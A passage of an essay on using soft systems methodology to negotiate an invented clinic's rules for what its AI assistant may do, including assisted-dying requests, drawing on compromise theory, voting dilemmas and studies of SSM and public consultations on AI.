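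The scores are the same in every row, so nobody's values have changed. If the assistant is going to stay as it is, the patients' group can "live with" a booking service it rejected a week earlier. It would be wrong to record this in the minutes as a softening of the group's views, because the group has only learned that it is likely to lose.

This also affected the rule on renewals, though less visibly. If those talks had failed, the doctors would have gone on signing every prescription, which suits most of them, so they could hold out for checks on at least 20% of renewals. If a health authority had announced that clinics without an agreement must let the assistant renew everything on the list, with checks on 5%, the doctors might have settled for 10%. The specification records their 20% minimum, but a later reader cannot tell how much of it came from concern about safety and how much from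 a strong bargaining position. The practitioner should write the fallback beside each party's limit.

A party can be in a weak position without anybody coercing it. Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise*, argues that coercion depends on a threat, which works only if the victim understands it as one. A patients' group that settles for little because it expects nothing better has not been threatened, so if the practitioner asks whether anyone pressured its members, they can honestly say no. A more useful question is what they would have requested if they had expected to win.

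The scores treat every refusal as negotiable, but some are not. Suppose the practitioner asks each group in private how it would respond to each fallback. The patients' group admits that it might accept explanation if the alternative were years of no help. The disability-rights group says that it would sign nothing beyond the present arrangement, even if refusing led straight to full help, because disabled people would take its signature as approval. There is then still no version that both groups accept, whatever the manager announces.

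### What kind of agreement an accommodation is

An accommodation that depends partly on one party's weakness may not last once that party becomes stronger. The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement mainly by whether they would survive such a change.

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compares a modus vivendi to a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps to the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, and either may abandon it when circumstances change. In an overlapping consensus, people with conflicting beliefs support the same principles of justice on moral grounds, though their grounds differ. One person may support basic liberties because her religion teaches toleration, and another because he follows Kant or Mill.

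Rawls tests whether an arrangement is a modus vivendi by asking whether people would still support it if their own side became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was a modus vivendi, because either side would have stopped once it was strong enough.

Most of permission 1 fails this test. If they could impose any rule they liked, the doctors would go back to approving every renewal and the manager would cut the checks. The rule that the assistant contacts only people the patient has named might pass. Members who fear being reported support it for privacy, the adviser on domestic violence supports it for safety, and both would probably keep it if they had all the power. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, which have to last for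 generations, so failing his test is not a serious fault in a clinic's rule on prescriptions. An agreement that rests on a balance of power can also last a long time if the balance does, and the doctors will keep their legal authority to prescribe unless the law changes.

The British philosopher John Gray regards modus vivendi as an ideal rather than a second best. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that human goods conflict and that some cannot be compared in value. Such a conflict can have several right solutions, so people who settle it differently need not be making a mistake. To live together, they therefore need "common institutions in which many forms of life can coexist" rather than shared values. Gray still thinks some ways of life are unacceptable, because he believes that some goods and evils are universal.

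On Gray's view, control over one's own death and security for people who fear becoming a burden could both be real goods, with no correct way to rank them. This would explain why better arguments have not ended the dispute, but the clinic cannot use it to decide which setting to choose.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, while leaving fundamental principles aside. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Judges can agree that a man should win his case, for example, without agreeing on a theory of justice. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a similar thought from a nineteenth-century defence of utility, that people who differ about the ultimate standard can often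 agree on intermediate principles.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds a second kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions. They are much less suitable for a specification, because courts can work out over decades what a constitution's phrases mean, but an engineer has to decide what a vague permission means, as with the first draft on alerts.

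An accommodation is usually a modus vivendi that takes the form of Sunstein's agreement on particulars. The doctors and the manager agree on checking 30% of renewals for different reasons, and either would change the figure if they could. Sunstein's participants explain their reasons only as deeply as the case needs, and their silence about fundamentals helps them get on. People who use SSM, by contrast, write their worldviews down and put them on the wall. That makes the reasons easier to trace, but it may also make a settlement harder, since a group that has publicly declared a principle can be embarrassed to depart from it.

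Discussing specific cases did not make permission 3 acceptable to both groups. They might have agreed that the assistant should "respect patients' dignity", but the case of the dictated request showed how far apart they were.

### Whether anyone ought to give way

The manager might try to buy an agreement. For example, the clinic could pay for a part-time care coordinator if the disability-rights group dropped its objection to full help. A package like this can be acceptable to everyone even when no rule on its own is, and the coordinator would do some good.

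Margalit's later book on compromise suggests why the group might be right to refuse. Starr, in *Cockroaches and Compromise*, reports that Margalit wants to leave wide room for democratic compromise but make some trade-offs morally taboo. Margalit calls a compromise "rotten" if it helps to "establish or maintain an inhuman regime, a regime of cruelty and humiliation". Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* adds that one rotten clause spoils an entire agreement, as a cockroach spoils soup. Margalit's main example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, which strengthened Nazi Germany by handing it the Sudetenland.

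Nothing a clinic does with its assistant is nearly as bad as the Munich agreement, and the word "rotten" will lose its meaning if people use it for every rule they hate. The disability-rights group could still argue that a service humiliates a disabled person if it offers help with dying within minutes but help with washing only after eight months. The patients' group could answer that it humiliates patients to need a stranger's permission before anyone will write down their request. Both groups would be applying Margalit's standard but reaching opposite conclusions. The clinic can still use his point about packages. It should not assume that a benefit elsewhere makes up for a clause that a party regards as degrading, and it should settle permission 3 separately from the other two.

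May goes further and doubts that disagreement by itself ever gives anyone a moral reason to compromise. He imagines Jane, a politician who holds what is in fact the best position on abortion. If she lacks the votes to get her way, she has a pragmatic reason to accept less. If her party wins a decisive majority, that reason disappears, and May argues that no other reason takes its place. He considers four candidates:

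- Complexity. The question is hard and Jane might be wrong. But the compromise might be wrong too, and splitting the difference does not make anyone more certain.
- Respect. Jane should respect reasonable opponents. She can do so by listening and answering their arguments, without adopting part of their policy.
- Accommodation, in the ordinary sense of including people. A democracy should include its minorities in the discussion, but it does not have to include every view in the result.
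- Reciprocity. Terms of cooperation should be fair to everyone, but fair terms may still be unacceptable to some reasonable people.

May also thinks that some questions have no middle way, such as whether a woman has a right to end an early pregnancy because she does not want to continue it.

If May is right, the patients' group has no moral reason to accept less than full help, only a practical one that depends on who holds power. That fits what happened when the fallback changed, and it suggests that the practitioner should not tell either group that decent people compromise. May does not consider pragmatic compromise shabby, however. He thinks preventing misery can be the weightiest moral reason a politician has, and that people should keep the deals they make.

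*What does morality require when we disagree?* challenges his conclusion. It starts from the premise that people have a moral reason to accept democratic decisions they think are mistaken. This can only be true if disagreement can change what is right, all things considered. If it can, disagreement could also give people a moral reason to compromise. The paper treats compromise, like voting, delegating to experts and tossing a coin, as a procedure people may have reason to accept when they disagree.

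May already allows for a principled commitment to majority rule, so the two sides differ over what follows from it. He could say that a defeated voter accepts the authority of the vote but still thinks the losing policy was right. This disagreement matters less for the clinic than the fact that nobody there has a democratic mandate like Jane's. She won an election, and May relies on her mandate when he says she is entitled to carry out her policy in full. A group at the clinic that got its way because it knew a journalist, or because the supplier's update happened to suit it, would be much less entitled to ignore the others. A reader can therefore accept May's argument about legislatures and still think the clinic needs a fair procedure.

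### The charge that accommodation preserves the status quo

When people can't agree, most organisations keep doing what they do now, so accommodations tend to stay close to present practice. Fuenmayor, who doubted that SSM's participants can speak openly, objected to this much more broadly. *The Historical Meaning of Present Systems Thinking* (Fuenmayor, 1997) describes two opposed purposes for systems thinking, which are to think about the whole structure of power that makes a situation possible and to accommodate the conflicting parties within the existing order. As Smith and Midgley explain his view, people who seek accommodations ask how to do things and neglect whether and why to do them. Those who want radical change then have to yield to more powerful people who take the present order for granted.

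Permission 3 partly supports his view. The clinic has held several meetings on what an assistant may do with a request to die, but none on why disabled patients wait eight months for a care worker. It was reasonable for one clinic to treat the shortage of care workers as a constraint, but if every clinic does so, nobody will discuss the wait.

Several systems thinkers replied to Fuenmayor and his colleagues in 1992. Jackson argued that rejecting accommodations paralyses action, because people who disagree and are unwilling to use force can act together only by reaching one. Flood objected that a detached critic gives people no say, even though they may freely choose to live under arrangements the critic dislikes. Mingers conceded that most users of SSM had served managers, but thought that users could equally well model an organisation's relationship with the power structures around it. At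 the clinic, that might mean writing a root definition of a system that decides who gets home care.

Smith and Midgley build on Jackson's reply by drawing on the British philosopher Gillian Rose, who wrote about pairs of ideas, such as law and ethics, that depend on each other but never fully fit together. People who thought the law was already perfectly ethical would stop noticing injustices that lawmakers had not foreseen. Smith and Midgley think accommodation and critique are related in the same way. An accommodation pauses criticism long enough for people to act, and later criticism shows what the accommodation left out. They also deny that accommodation always protects the status quo, since people with different views sometimes agree on a substantial change.

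Their two cases give this some support. In the first, reported by Winstanley and colleagues in 2005, farmers wanted a dam to store water against drought. The researchers worked with the farmers and the local council, as a narrower study would have, but also brought in people who cared about wildlife, kayaking, fishing and birdwatching. Everyone compared the options against a shared list of criteria, and they arrived at a broader plan that included a dam. The council later held a public consultation on this plan and another that it had developed without such participation, and every objection was to the other plan. However, the plans also differed in content, so participation may not fully explain the difference in objections.

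The second case concerned antibiotics and similar drugs in American farming. Beef farmers, dairy farmers, public health professionals and consumer advocates distrusted each other, so the researchers held separate workshops and planned to bring the groups together later. The covid-19 pandemic prevented the joint meetings, so the researchers analysed the material themselves and circulated a report. Nobody has acted on it. Smith and Midgley take this as an example of critique without accommodation. The example is weak because the pandemic also changed the priorities of the government and the industry, which might have ignored a joint plan too.

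Neither case included a party that rejected every available version, so the cases offer little help with permission 3 itself. But they suggest that the clinic should keep discussing the disability-rights group's criticism after making a rule. For example, it could count the patients who ask about dying and lack care, and send the figures to whoever funds home care.

Another response to Fuenmayor is to use SSM only where nobody coerces anybody. Flood and Jackson once sorted systems methods this way, placing SSM under complex "pluralist" situations, where people differ but can negotiate, and putting only a question mark under complex "coercive" ones. Tsoukas (1993), in *The Road to Emancipation Is Through Organizational Development*, found the scheme confused. Flood and Jackson presented it as a way to sort the assumptions behind methods, but they also used it to sort real situations, which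 requires someone to know in advance whether a situation is coercive. Nobody could give a single answer for the clinic, because the manager and the doctors negotiate as near equals, while a patient in the same room may be afraid to contradict the doctor who prescribes her medicine.

### Five ways to decide

Somebody still has to decide what the assistant does tomorrow. The clinic could use any of five methods, and none of them is neutral:

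| Method | At the clinic | Whose values it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibit until everyone agrees | The assistant goes on telling patients to speak to a doctor. | The disability-rights group's, and in general those of whoever prefers things as they are |
| Different settings for different users or sites | Each patient switches help on or off, or each clinic in the area chooses. | The patients' group's, because the method treats a request as a private choice |
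| Rights that no bargain may override | A fixed list applies whatever the parties agree, such as a ban on the assistant raising the subject first. | Those of whoever writes the list |
| A vote | The majority decides. | The majority's, and those of whoever chooses the voters and the question |
| A decision by an accountable authority | The manager and the senior doctor decide, record any dissent and set a review date. | The authority's |

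People often defend prohibition as the cautious choice because the clinic can lift a ban later but cannot reverse a death, and this is a serious argument when the tool is new and untested. But delay is also irreversible for a patient who dies in distress while the parties are still talking. Requiring everyone's agreement also gives each party a veto, and a party that likes the present arrangement has no reason to negotiate.

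Different settings seem to suit Gray's idea of coexistence, because patients who want help get it and the rest never see it. But Hausheer points out in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, that one group may see intrusion where another sees peaceful coexistence. The disability-rights group mainly fears what happens to disabled people generally when a clinic offers this service before it can offer them care, rather than that its own members will choose the wrong setting. A private setting does not address that fear. Settings work much better for alerts, where a patient who names no contact mostly affects herself.

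Separate arrangements may also leave objectors more involved than they appear to. The American political theorists Gutmann and Thompson suggested that only taxpayers who support abortion rights should pay for abortions out of their taxes. May calls this cosmetic, because opponents' taxes would have to fill the gaps elsewhere. The clinic would have the same problem if it let doctors opt out of assisted-dying requests. The objectors would still help keep the service going by taking on other patients while their colleagues handled those requests. But opting out would spare them the conversations, which may be reason enough to allow it.

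A list of rights protects people who would do badly if no agreement were reached, since they do not have to bargain for what is on it. Both groups would accept that the assistant must never raise assisted dying first, never describe a patient as a burden, and always let the patient reach a person. But on the main question, the patients' group claims a right to help with a lawful request, while the disability-rights group claims a right to live without a health service that makes dying the easier option. A list can include both claims, but somebody then has to decide which takes priority.

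Voting treats the voters as equals, but it is not obvious who at the clinic should vote. If each of the four parties has one vote, an organisation with thirty members counts as much as all the registered patients. If every patient has a vote, disabled people will be a small minority on a question that may affect them most. Voting is also more complicated when a rule rests on more than one reason.

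### How a majority can permit what most voters reject

Suppose the clinic asks a panel of three to decide on full help: a member of the patients' group, a doctor and a member of the disability-rights group. They agree that the clinic should permit it only if two statements are both true:

- The assistant can draft a request without influencing the patient.
- The clinic may offer this help while some patients still lack care.

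| Voter | Drafts without influence? | May offer it while some lack care? | Permit full help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Disability-rights group | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The doctor could live with full help but would vote against it, because she thinks the assistant's phrasing might steer a hesitant patient. The disability-rights member believes a machine could take dictation fairly but objects to what the clinic would be offering first. Each voter is consistent, but if the panel votes on one statement at a time, both statements pass and the clinic permits something that two of the three voters reject. If the panel votes directly on full help, the clinic refuses it, even though a majority accepts each condition for permitting it.

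Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it in courts, where several judges may have to decide whether there was a contract and whether someone broke it. The dilemma means that whoever chooses the voting procedure can sometimes choose the result.

The dilemma is a problem for specifications, which people normally draft clause by clause. If the panel votes on each statement, the recorded reasons support the rule, but most of the panel opposes it. If it votes on the rule itself, most of the panel supports the result, but the majority's recorded views on the two statements support the opposite result, so an auditor could not trace the decision to its reasons. The panel could require a majority for each statement and for the rule as a whole. That prevents a permission that most voters reject, but it makes refusal more likely and so favours people who prefer things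 as they are. The clinic should choose a voting method before anyone knows how the votes will fall.

Permissions 1 and 2 avoided the dilemma because every party accepted each of them as a whole.

### A decision with the dissent recorded

Letting an accountable authority decide seems the least bad method for the clinic. This does not make the result more correct, and the authority's own values will influence the decision. But patients and regulators know whom to blame, and the authority does not have to pretend that anyone agreed. Utah settled its dispute in roughly this way when the state kept its programme running and the medical board's objections stayed on the public record.

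Suppose the manager and the senior doctor write this rule for adults registered at the clinic:

| Clause | Rule | Who supports it, and who dissents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 Missing care | If a patient who raises assisted dying lacks care and consents, the assistant tells a member of staff, who phones within two working days. | All parties agreed. |
| 3.2 Questions | The assistant never raises the subject. If the patient does, it answers from a text that the doctors have approved, and books a doctor within two working days. | Decided by the manager and the senior doctor. The disability-rights group dissents: the clinic should not make asking to die easier while people wait for care. |
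| 3.3 Drafting | The assistant does not draft requests. A nurse writes down the patient's own words within two working days and asks about care afterwards. | Decided by the manager and the senior doctor, who do not think anyone can yet check a private conversation for influence. The patients' group dissents: patients should not have to go through a nurse. |
| 3.4 Oversight | Each month an independent clinician reads conversations from patients who have agreed to this, and looks for signs that the assistant encouraged or discouraged them. | Doctors: an approved text does not guarantee an approved conversation. |
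| 3.5 Withdrawal and review | The manager or any doctor may suspend clause 3.2 at once. The parties meet again after 12 months, and the rule stays in force until there is a new decision. | Both groups asked for the review. |

The manager and the senior doctor support the rule because every patient can still make a lawful request within days, without relying on an assistant whose influence nobody can measure. The rule falls between the two groups' positions, but they should not defend it on that ground, since being in the middle does not make a rule right. It also looks much like the doctors' own rich picture, in which the machine stays out of the consulting room. Each group should write its own dissent, because the winning side tends to make an objection sound milder when summarizing it.

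Clause 3.5 also keeps the present rule as the fallback if the groups haven't agreed on a new one after 12 months. If the rule lapsed into no help, the disability-rights group could win by waiting, and the patients' group could do the same if it lapsed into full help. Neither group likes the present rule best, so both have a reason to come back and argue.

SSM could not have produced this decision, but because of it the people at the review will know what the disagreement was about. If the supplier announces a model that takes dictation perfectly, they will see from the record that this bears on clause 3.3 but does not address the disability-rights group's objection. If the wait for a care worker falls from eight months to two weeks, they will see that the group's main reason has weakened and can ask whether it still objects.

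## Evidence on how well the method works, and how it compares with other ways of gathering views

The clinic is invented, so the three rules its parties reached are not evidence that SSM works. Nobody appears to have published a study of people using SSM to decide what a deployed AI system may do. The evidence therefore has to come from one study of an imaginary health app, uses of SSM on other problems, and other methods that companies and researchers have used to gather views on AI.

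### The nearest study of SSM and AI

Goirand, Austin and Clay-Williams (2023), in *Mapping the flow of knowledge as guidance for ethics implementation*, combined SSM with critical systems heuristics to examine a hypothetical app for people with COVID-19 who were staying at home. The app would collect patients' symptoms and vital signs, advise their doctors, and help health agencies track outbreaks. In 2022, 25 patients, health workers and technology specialists discussed it in three 90-minute online sessions, and all but one attended only one session. The first group started with a simple diagram of the doctor, the patient and the app, and added the information that passes between them. Each later group continued working on the previous group's diagram. Participants also answered boundary questions, such as who should benefit from the app and who should be able to opt out.

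The diagram brought out differences in worldview. The first group wanted the patient in the middle instead of the app, while the second, which had more technology specialists, put the data in the middle. But everyone worked on one shared diagram. The researchers do not report any root definitions or separate models for opposing views, so they did not test the part of SSM the clinic relied on most.

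They also measured how long each person spoke, which few studies of SSM do. In the third session, one data scientist took up about a third of the speaking time in a group of ten. A woman from the general-practice side, who rated her knowledge of AI at two out of seven, spoke for under two minutes. Another participant wondered afterwards if she belonged in a beginners' group. Yet 20 of the 21 people who answered a poll said that they had felt heard. People may be content to listen to an expert, and several said they had learned from one. But a facilitator who relied on the poll would not have noticed how unevenly people spoke.

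The sessions produced a diagram, a set of themes and some proposals that resemble permissions: the clinician should make the final decision, users should be able to leave and have their data removed, and an independent body should audit the data and the algorithm. These proposals are much less precise than the clinic's rules. Someone remarked that an app that decides nothing might be unnecessary, which is close to the manager's case for automatic renewals, but the discussion did not settle how much the app could decide. Goirand and colleagues also say that their study does not establish who could halt the programme, so the result lacks one of the five parts of a permission.

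The result would also fail the test of traceable reasons, because the researchers deliberately did not attribute contributions to individuals. They regarded the diagram as the product of the whole conversation. This approach suits people exploring a subject together better than people writing a specification.

The sample also had gaps. The researchers recruited through their own networks, 23 of the 25 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and nobody represented investors. One researcher ran the sessions and analysed the results. *A systems approach to implementing ethics in a COVID-19 AI application* (2023), a book chapter by the same team, appears to describe the same exercise, so it does not count as a second study.

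### What health-care studies have reported

There is far more evidence on SSM in health care generally. Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite (2020), in *Change and improvement 50 years in the making*, searched six databases and found 49 studies that had used SSM in health care and described their data. They were published between 1986 and 2019, and more than half came from the United Kingdom.

| What the studies reported | Number out of 49 |
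| --- | --- |
| A case-study design | 43 |
| An experimental design | 2 |
| Building activity models | 33 |
| Writing root definitions | 29 |
| Comparing the models with the real situation | 17 |
| Involving patients, relatives or their representatives | 14 |
| Proposing improvements and carrying them out | 5 |

Only about a third of the studies described comparing the models with what really happens, although the models are built for that comparison. Some researchers may have made the comparison without reporting it. In 22 studies, the people concerned only supplied information, for example in interviews, and the researchers did the SSM work themselves. This suggests that, although health services have used SSM for decades, doctors and patients did not debate the models in most cases.

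Another 20 studies proposed improvements but did not report carrying them out. The five that did had some encouraging results. One hospital made its surgical shifts more flexible and cancelled fewer operations because of expected overtime. A clinic changed its appointment rules and shortened its waiting times. In a critical care unit, the share of patients who left alive with stable vital signs rose from 93.8% to 99.5%, but the unit had combined SSM with mindfulness to introduce the practices of "high reliability" organisations, so nobody can tell how much SSM contributed. In another case, a team was working better three years after an SSM study had modelled how it should function, but the researchers said they could not establish whether SSM was the cause.

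Augustsson and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to judge whether SSM is effective in health care. They suggest that its strength may be in helping people understand a problem and propose changes, and that carrying out those changes may require other methods. They also suspect that studies work better when they involve more of the people concerned, but they could not test this because so many studies described their participants poorly.

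A more recent review had similar results. *Improving the mental health care process in response to Covid-19 pandemic* (2023), a study of mental health care in prison, includes a search that found 158 documents on SSM and health. The researchers analysed 69 of them, and about 86% were case studies.

Surveys of users, such as Mingers and Taylor's (1992), can show what people use SSM for and whether they like it. But people who tried it once and gave up are less likely to be on a mailing list of users or to reply, so a high rating would be hard to interpret. Wing (2016), in *On Improving the Understanding of Software Requirements by Clients*, thinks that few practitioners use SSM compared with the amount of research on it, and attributes this to complex projects needing more than one methodology.

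### Sugar growers and a miller

Most of the health-care studies dealt with people who wanted roughly the same thing, such as a better service. Sugar growers and millers have more sharply opposed interests. They depend on each other to produce sugar but compete over how to divide the proceeds.

*An Application of Soft Systems Methodology in the Sugar Industry* (Gerwel Proches and Bodhanya, 2015) reports work with the growers, the miller and others in one undisclosed area. The researchers interviewed 12 people in July 2010. In September, eight people drew rich pictures at a half-day workshop. The researchers then wrote eight root definitions and built a model from each. In October, eight growers and three representatives of the mill voted on which model to discuss. They considered five of the subjects critical, including a better division of the proceeds, but chose to work on delivering good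 cane consistently.

The group may have avoided the real conflict, over the division of proceeds, or it may have sensibly chosen something that it could change, since people saw the division as a matter for the whole industry. The miller did not outvote the growers, who had a clear majority in the room. But participants in the first workshop had admitted that they might not have been completely honest in front of the others, for fear of damaging relationships, so a vote in front of the same people is a poor way to find out what they most want to discuss.

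The chosen definition could not have revealed much disagreement, because its entry for worldview, "Follow good agricultural practices and ensure efficient transport to the mill", is a means that nobody opposes. A grower might have defined a system to give growers a fair share of the income from sugar, while a miller might have defined one to give shareholders a reason to keep the mill open. The group could then have asked what each side would do differently in practice.

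The definition also names the hauliers, who drive the cane to the mill, as joint owners of the system, but no haulier attended the second workshop. Those who attended thought the area should have three or four hauliers instead of about 17, and one action they listed was to introduce a single major haulier. Most existing hauliers would presumably have lost work, so this was an accommodation only in the sense that nobody present had to give up much.

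The study failed by SSM's own standard, which is action to improve the situation. Senior decision-makers from the mill were absent, so nobody could make a firm commitment, and the paper reports no later change in how people grew, hauled or paid for cane. Gerwel Proches and Bodhanya acknowledge this, and add that SSM gives a facilitator little guidance on getting from a list of issues to action. They still conclude that the study illustrated the value of SSM, because participants came to understand one another's concerns. Participants said so in their evaluations, and that understanding may have been worth a day of their time, but it is a much smaller benefit than a settlement between opposed commercial interests.

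The clinic avoided two of these problems. Its manager and doctors attended and could commit themselves. The three permissions were also on the agenda from the start, so nobody could vote to discuss appointment letters instead.

### Why case studies cannot show that SSM beats a meeting

Almost all of this evidence comes from action research. Without a comparison group, the researchers cannot tell what would have happened if the same people had held a few well-run meetings instead. Organisations also tend to ask for help when things are at their worst, and some of those situations would have improved anyway.

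Selective publication makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 organisations use SSM and 60 are pleased with the outcome. If half of the pleased organisations publish an account but only a tenth of the others do, readers will find 30 successes and 4 failures, an apparent success rate of 88%. Ordinary meetings might also have pleased 60 organisations, but readers would be unlikely to learn this because few people write articles about them.

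The researchers often also judge their own work. Wing combined SSM with critical systems heuristics and a third method, applied the combination to the management of a South African housing estate, and evaluated it herself through action research. Even honest researchers can notice a lively discussion more readily than a participant who says little, and after months of work they have reason to hope for a good result.

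Jackson (2025) takes a more favourable view in *The Future of Systems Thinking Through the Lens of Action Research*. He says that systems thinking has a good track record in practice, and gives SSM as the best example of a methodology that its developer perfected through action research. His account of how SSM improved is persuasive. The Lancaster researchers learned from the Concorde study, without a control group, that they had modelled the wrong kind of project. But finding and repairing a method's faults does not show that the repaired method is better than an alternative.

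Checkland's requirement that outsiders be able to follow the research does not fill the gap either, because even a complete record of a meeting that used models cannot show how the meeting would have gone without them.

None of this shows that SSM is worse than an ordinary meeting. The clinic has to use some method, and the alternatives a manager would probably think of first, such as a staff meeting or an email consultation, are no better supported by evidence for this purpose. SSM at least makes people write down what they disagree about, which is a reasonable argument for trying it, although this benefit hasn't been tested.

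### Public exercises on AI rules

AI companies have consulted far more people about their rules than any of these SSM studies did. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted over 1,100 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast about 38,000 votes. Polis sorts people into groups whose members vote alike, and can pick out the statements that every group supports.

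The public voters fell into two groups, which agreed about most things. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The exercise took public votes through to a working model, which no SSM study has done.

The process used to write the constitution left out questions on which participants deeply disagreed. Some wanted the chatbot to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither statement had enough support across the two groups, so neither went into the constitution. At the clinic, the same process would probably have produced the clause on missing care, which both the patients' group and the disability-rights group support, but no clause on whether the assistant may draft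 an assisted-dying request. A clinic can't leave that question out, because the assistant has to respond in some way when a patient asks for a draft.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank several possible replies to sensitive prompts and explain their rankings. It then compared their preferences with its *Model Spec*. The preferences mostly matched the document, and where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. People who have never thought about rules for AI can still say which of two replies they prefer, and their explanations give the company reasons to consider. But the participants did not have to respond to one another, and OpenAI decided which objections to act on.

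Deliberative polling, the method used by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives people more time to think. A sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the subject in small groups, asks experts questions, and then answers the same survey again. The lab's 2023 forum with Meta on generative AI had about 1,500 participants from four countries. The lab has since worked with several companies on a forum about AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), with participants from the United States and India.

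Deliberative polling produces percentages from before and after discussion. A minority view is recorded as a percentage, and its reasons may be in the transcripts, but the participants do not have to find a rule that the minority could live with. That may be an advantage, because nobody has a reason to pressure the last person who disagrees, but the company still has to write the rule afterwards.

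### Mapping a city's welfare algorithm

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent exercise that has much in common with SSM. Some Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use. The study examined one city's entry on Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on whether someone is eligible. The eight participants were four city staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates between citizens and the city), and two from civil society organisations.

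Six of them took part in the mapping. The researchers first drew a map of the people, documents and organisations around Avola, based mainly on the register. City staff worked on it in one three-hour workshop, and the ombudsman's staff and civil society organisations in another. Each person spent 40 minutes marking what was missing or unclear, then 40 minutes discussing it with the others. The researchers merged the six maps into one, using a different colour for each group.

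The groups noticed different things. City staff added the politicians who commission and oversee Avola. The civil society participants added more ways to complain, and asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and when. They also pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make their decisions. The researchers later read one of these assessments. Its only information about errors was that they happen but are too marginal to put a number on.

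The researchers then used the merged map in a system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a type of safety analysis. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who controls what, looks for actions that could be unsafe, and describes how each might lead to a loss. In one scenario, Avola works from outdated records and wrongly advises against granting benefits. The caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law", and an eligible person gets nothing. In another, the city deals with complaints one at a time, so nobody notices that many have the same cause.

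This is more precise than most of what SSM produces, and readers can trace each addition to a group by its colour. But the output is a list of dangers, and somebody still has to decide what the tool may do. The analysis also starts with losses people want to prevent, and opponents may disagree about them. The researchers listed wrongful denial of benefits, whereas a finance official might have added payments to ineligible people. The clinic's doctors and patients would also list different losses.

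The ombudsman's staff objected to the map and added the least to it. One said that their work was about "the human interest" and required a completely different way of thinking. Another noticed that the only human connection on the map was the meeting between citizen and caseworker. De Troya and colleagues report the objection fairly, but a map of control and feedback can't show what the staff felt was missing. A rich picture could, because anyone can draw a frightened person at a desk. No caseworkers or benefit claimants took part, and the city's staff never had to discuss the map with its critics.

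The clinic could still use STPA once its parties have agreed on a rule. STPA lists ways an action can be unsafe, such as someone failing to take it, taking it too late or taking it in the wrong conditions. The practitioner goes through this list for the clause that requires the nurse to read each flagged conversation within ten minutes. The clinic may share its nurse with neighbouring clinics, so two urgent messages could arrive together, and the rule does not specify who reads the second. Nobody had raised this in months of debate about confidentiality. The parties add a requirement that the software ring a second clinician if a message is unopened after ten minutes.

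### SSM beside the alternatives

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above, because nobody has measured the methods against each other.

| | SSM | Survey | Deliberative forum | Statement voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | About 10 to 30 | Hundreds or thousands | Hundreds or more, in small groups | Hundreds or thousands |
| Depth of reasons | High, if people speak honestly | Low, unless people explain their answers | Fairly high | Low: one sentence per statement |
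| Precision of output | Low until someone drafts a specification | High for the questions asked, but no rule | Percentages for each proposal | Short principles |
| Cost | Many hours for each person, and a skilled practitioner | Minutes for each person, and a good sample | A day or more for each person, with experts and briefing material | Minutes for each person, and someone to screen statements |
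| Deep disagreement | Sets out both sides; may find a rule they can live with | Counts each side | Counts each side after discussion | Identifies the groups, then usually keeps what they share |

One of SSM's main weaknesses is that a few people speak for many, and a survey or a vote can correct this. Suppose the clinic has 8,000 patients and wants to know what share would name a contact for the assistant to alert. If 400 patients chosen at random reply, the result should be within about 5 percentage points of the true figure. The clinic could then check whether the patients' group is typical of patients as a whole.

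The same survey would be of little use on assisted dying. If 5% of patients depend on care at home, the sample would include only about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 22 points. The clinic could survey more of them, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give their view.

It also seems better for the clinic to use SSM first, to find the right questions, and then a survey, to find out how many people hold each view. Doctors and patients turned out to mean different things by "approving" a renewal, so an early survey on approval would have produced misleading percentages.

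### A fair trial

To test whether SSM works better than ordinary facilitated meetings, researchers could recruit organisations with a real dispute over an AI system and randomly assign each to one or the other. Both groups should invite the same kinds of people, spend the same number of hours, and have the same fallback if they can't agree, since that affects what people will accept. Facilitators of the ordinary meetings could interview people privately and draft proposals, but would not use root definitions or activity models.

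Supporters of soft systems methodology (SSM) should choose its facilitators, and experienced mediators should run the comparison meetings. Otherwise, supporters of whichever method did worse could blame the people who ran it. The SSM facilitators would have to write a definition for each opposing view, build models from those definitions and compare the models with what happens now. They could adapt everything else, which should largely answer the objection that SSM is a set of principles rather than a fixed procedure.

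Augustsson and colleagues recommend judging SSM by whether people understand the problem better, propose improvements, carry them out, and get good results. For AI permissions, the outcome measures could be more specific:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Readers apply the rule alike | Two outsiders apply it separately to 40 test cases. |
| Compliance can be checked | An auditor tries to check each clause against sample records. |
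| Reasons can be traced | An outsider identifies who asked for each clause, and that person confirms or corrects the reason. |
| Acceptance is real | A week later, each party says privately whether it can live with the rule. |
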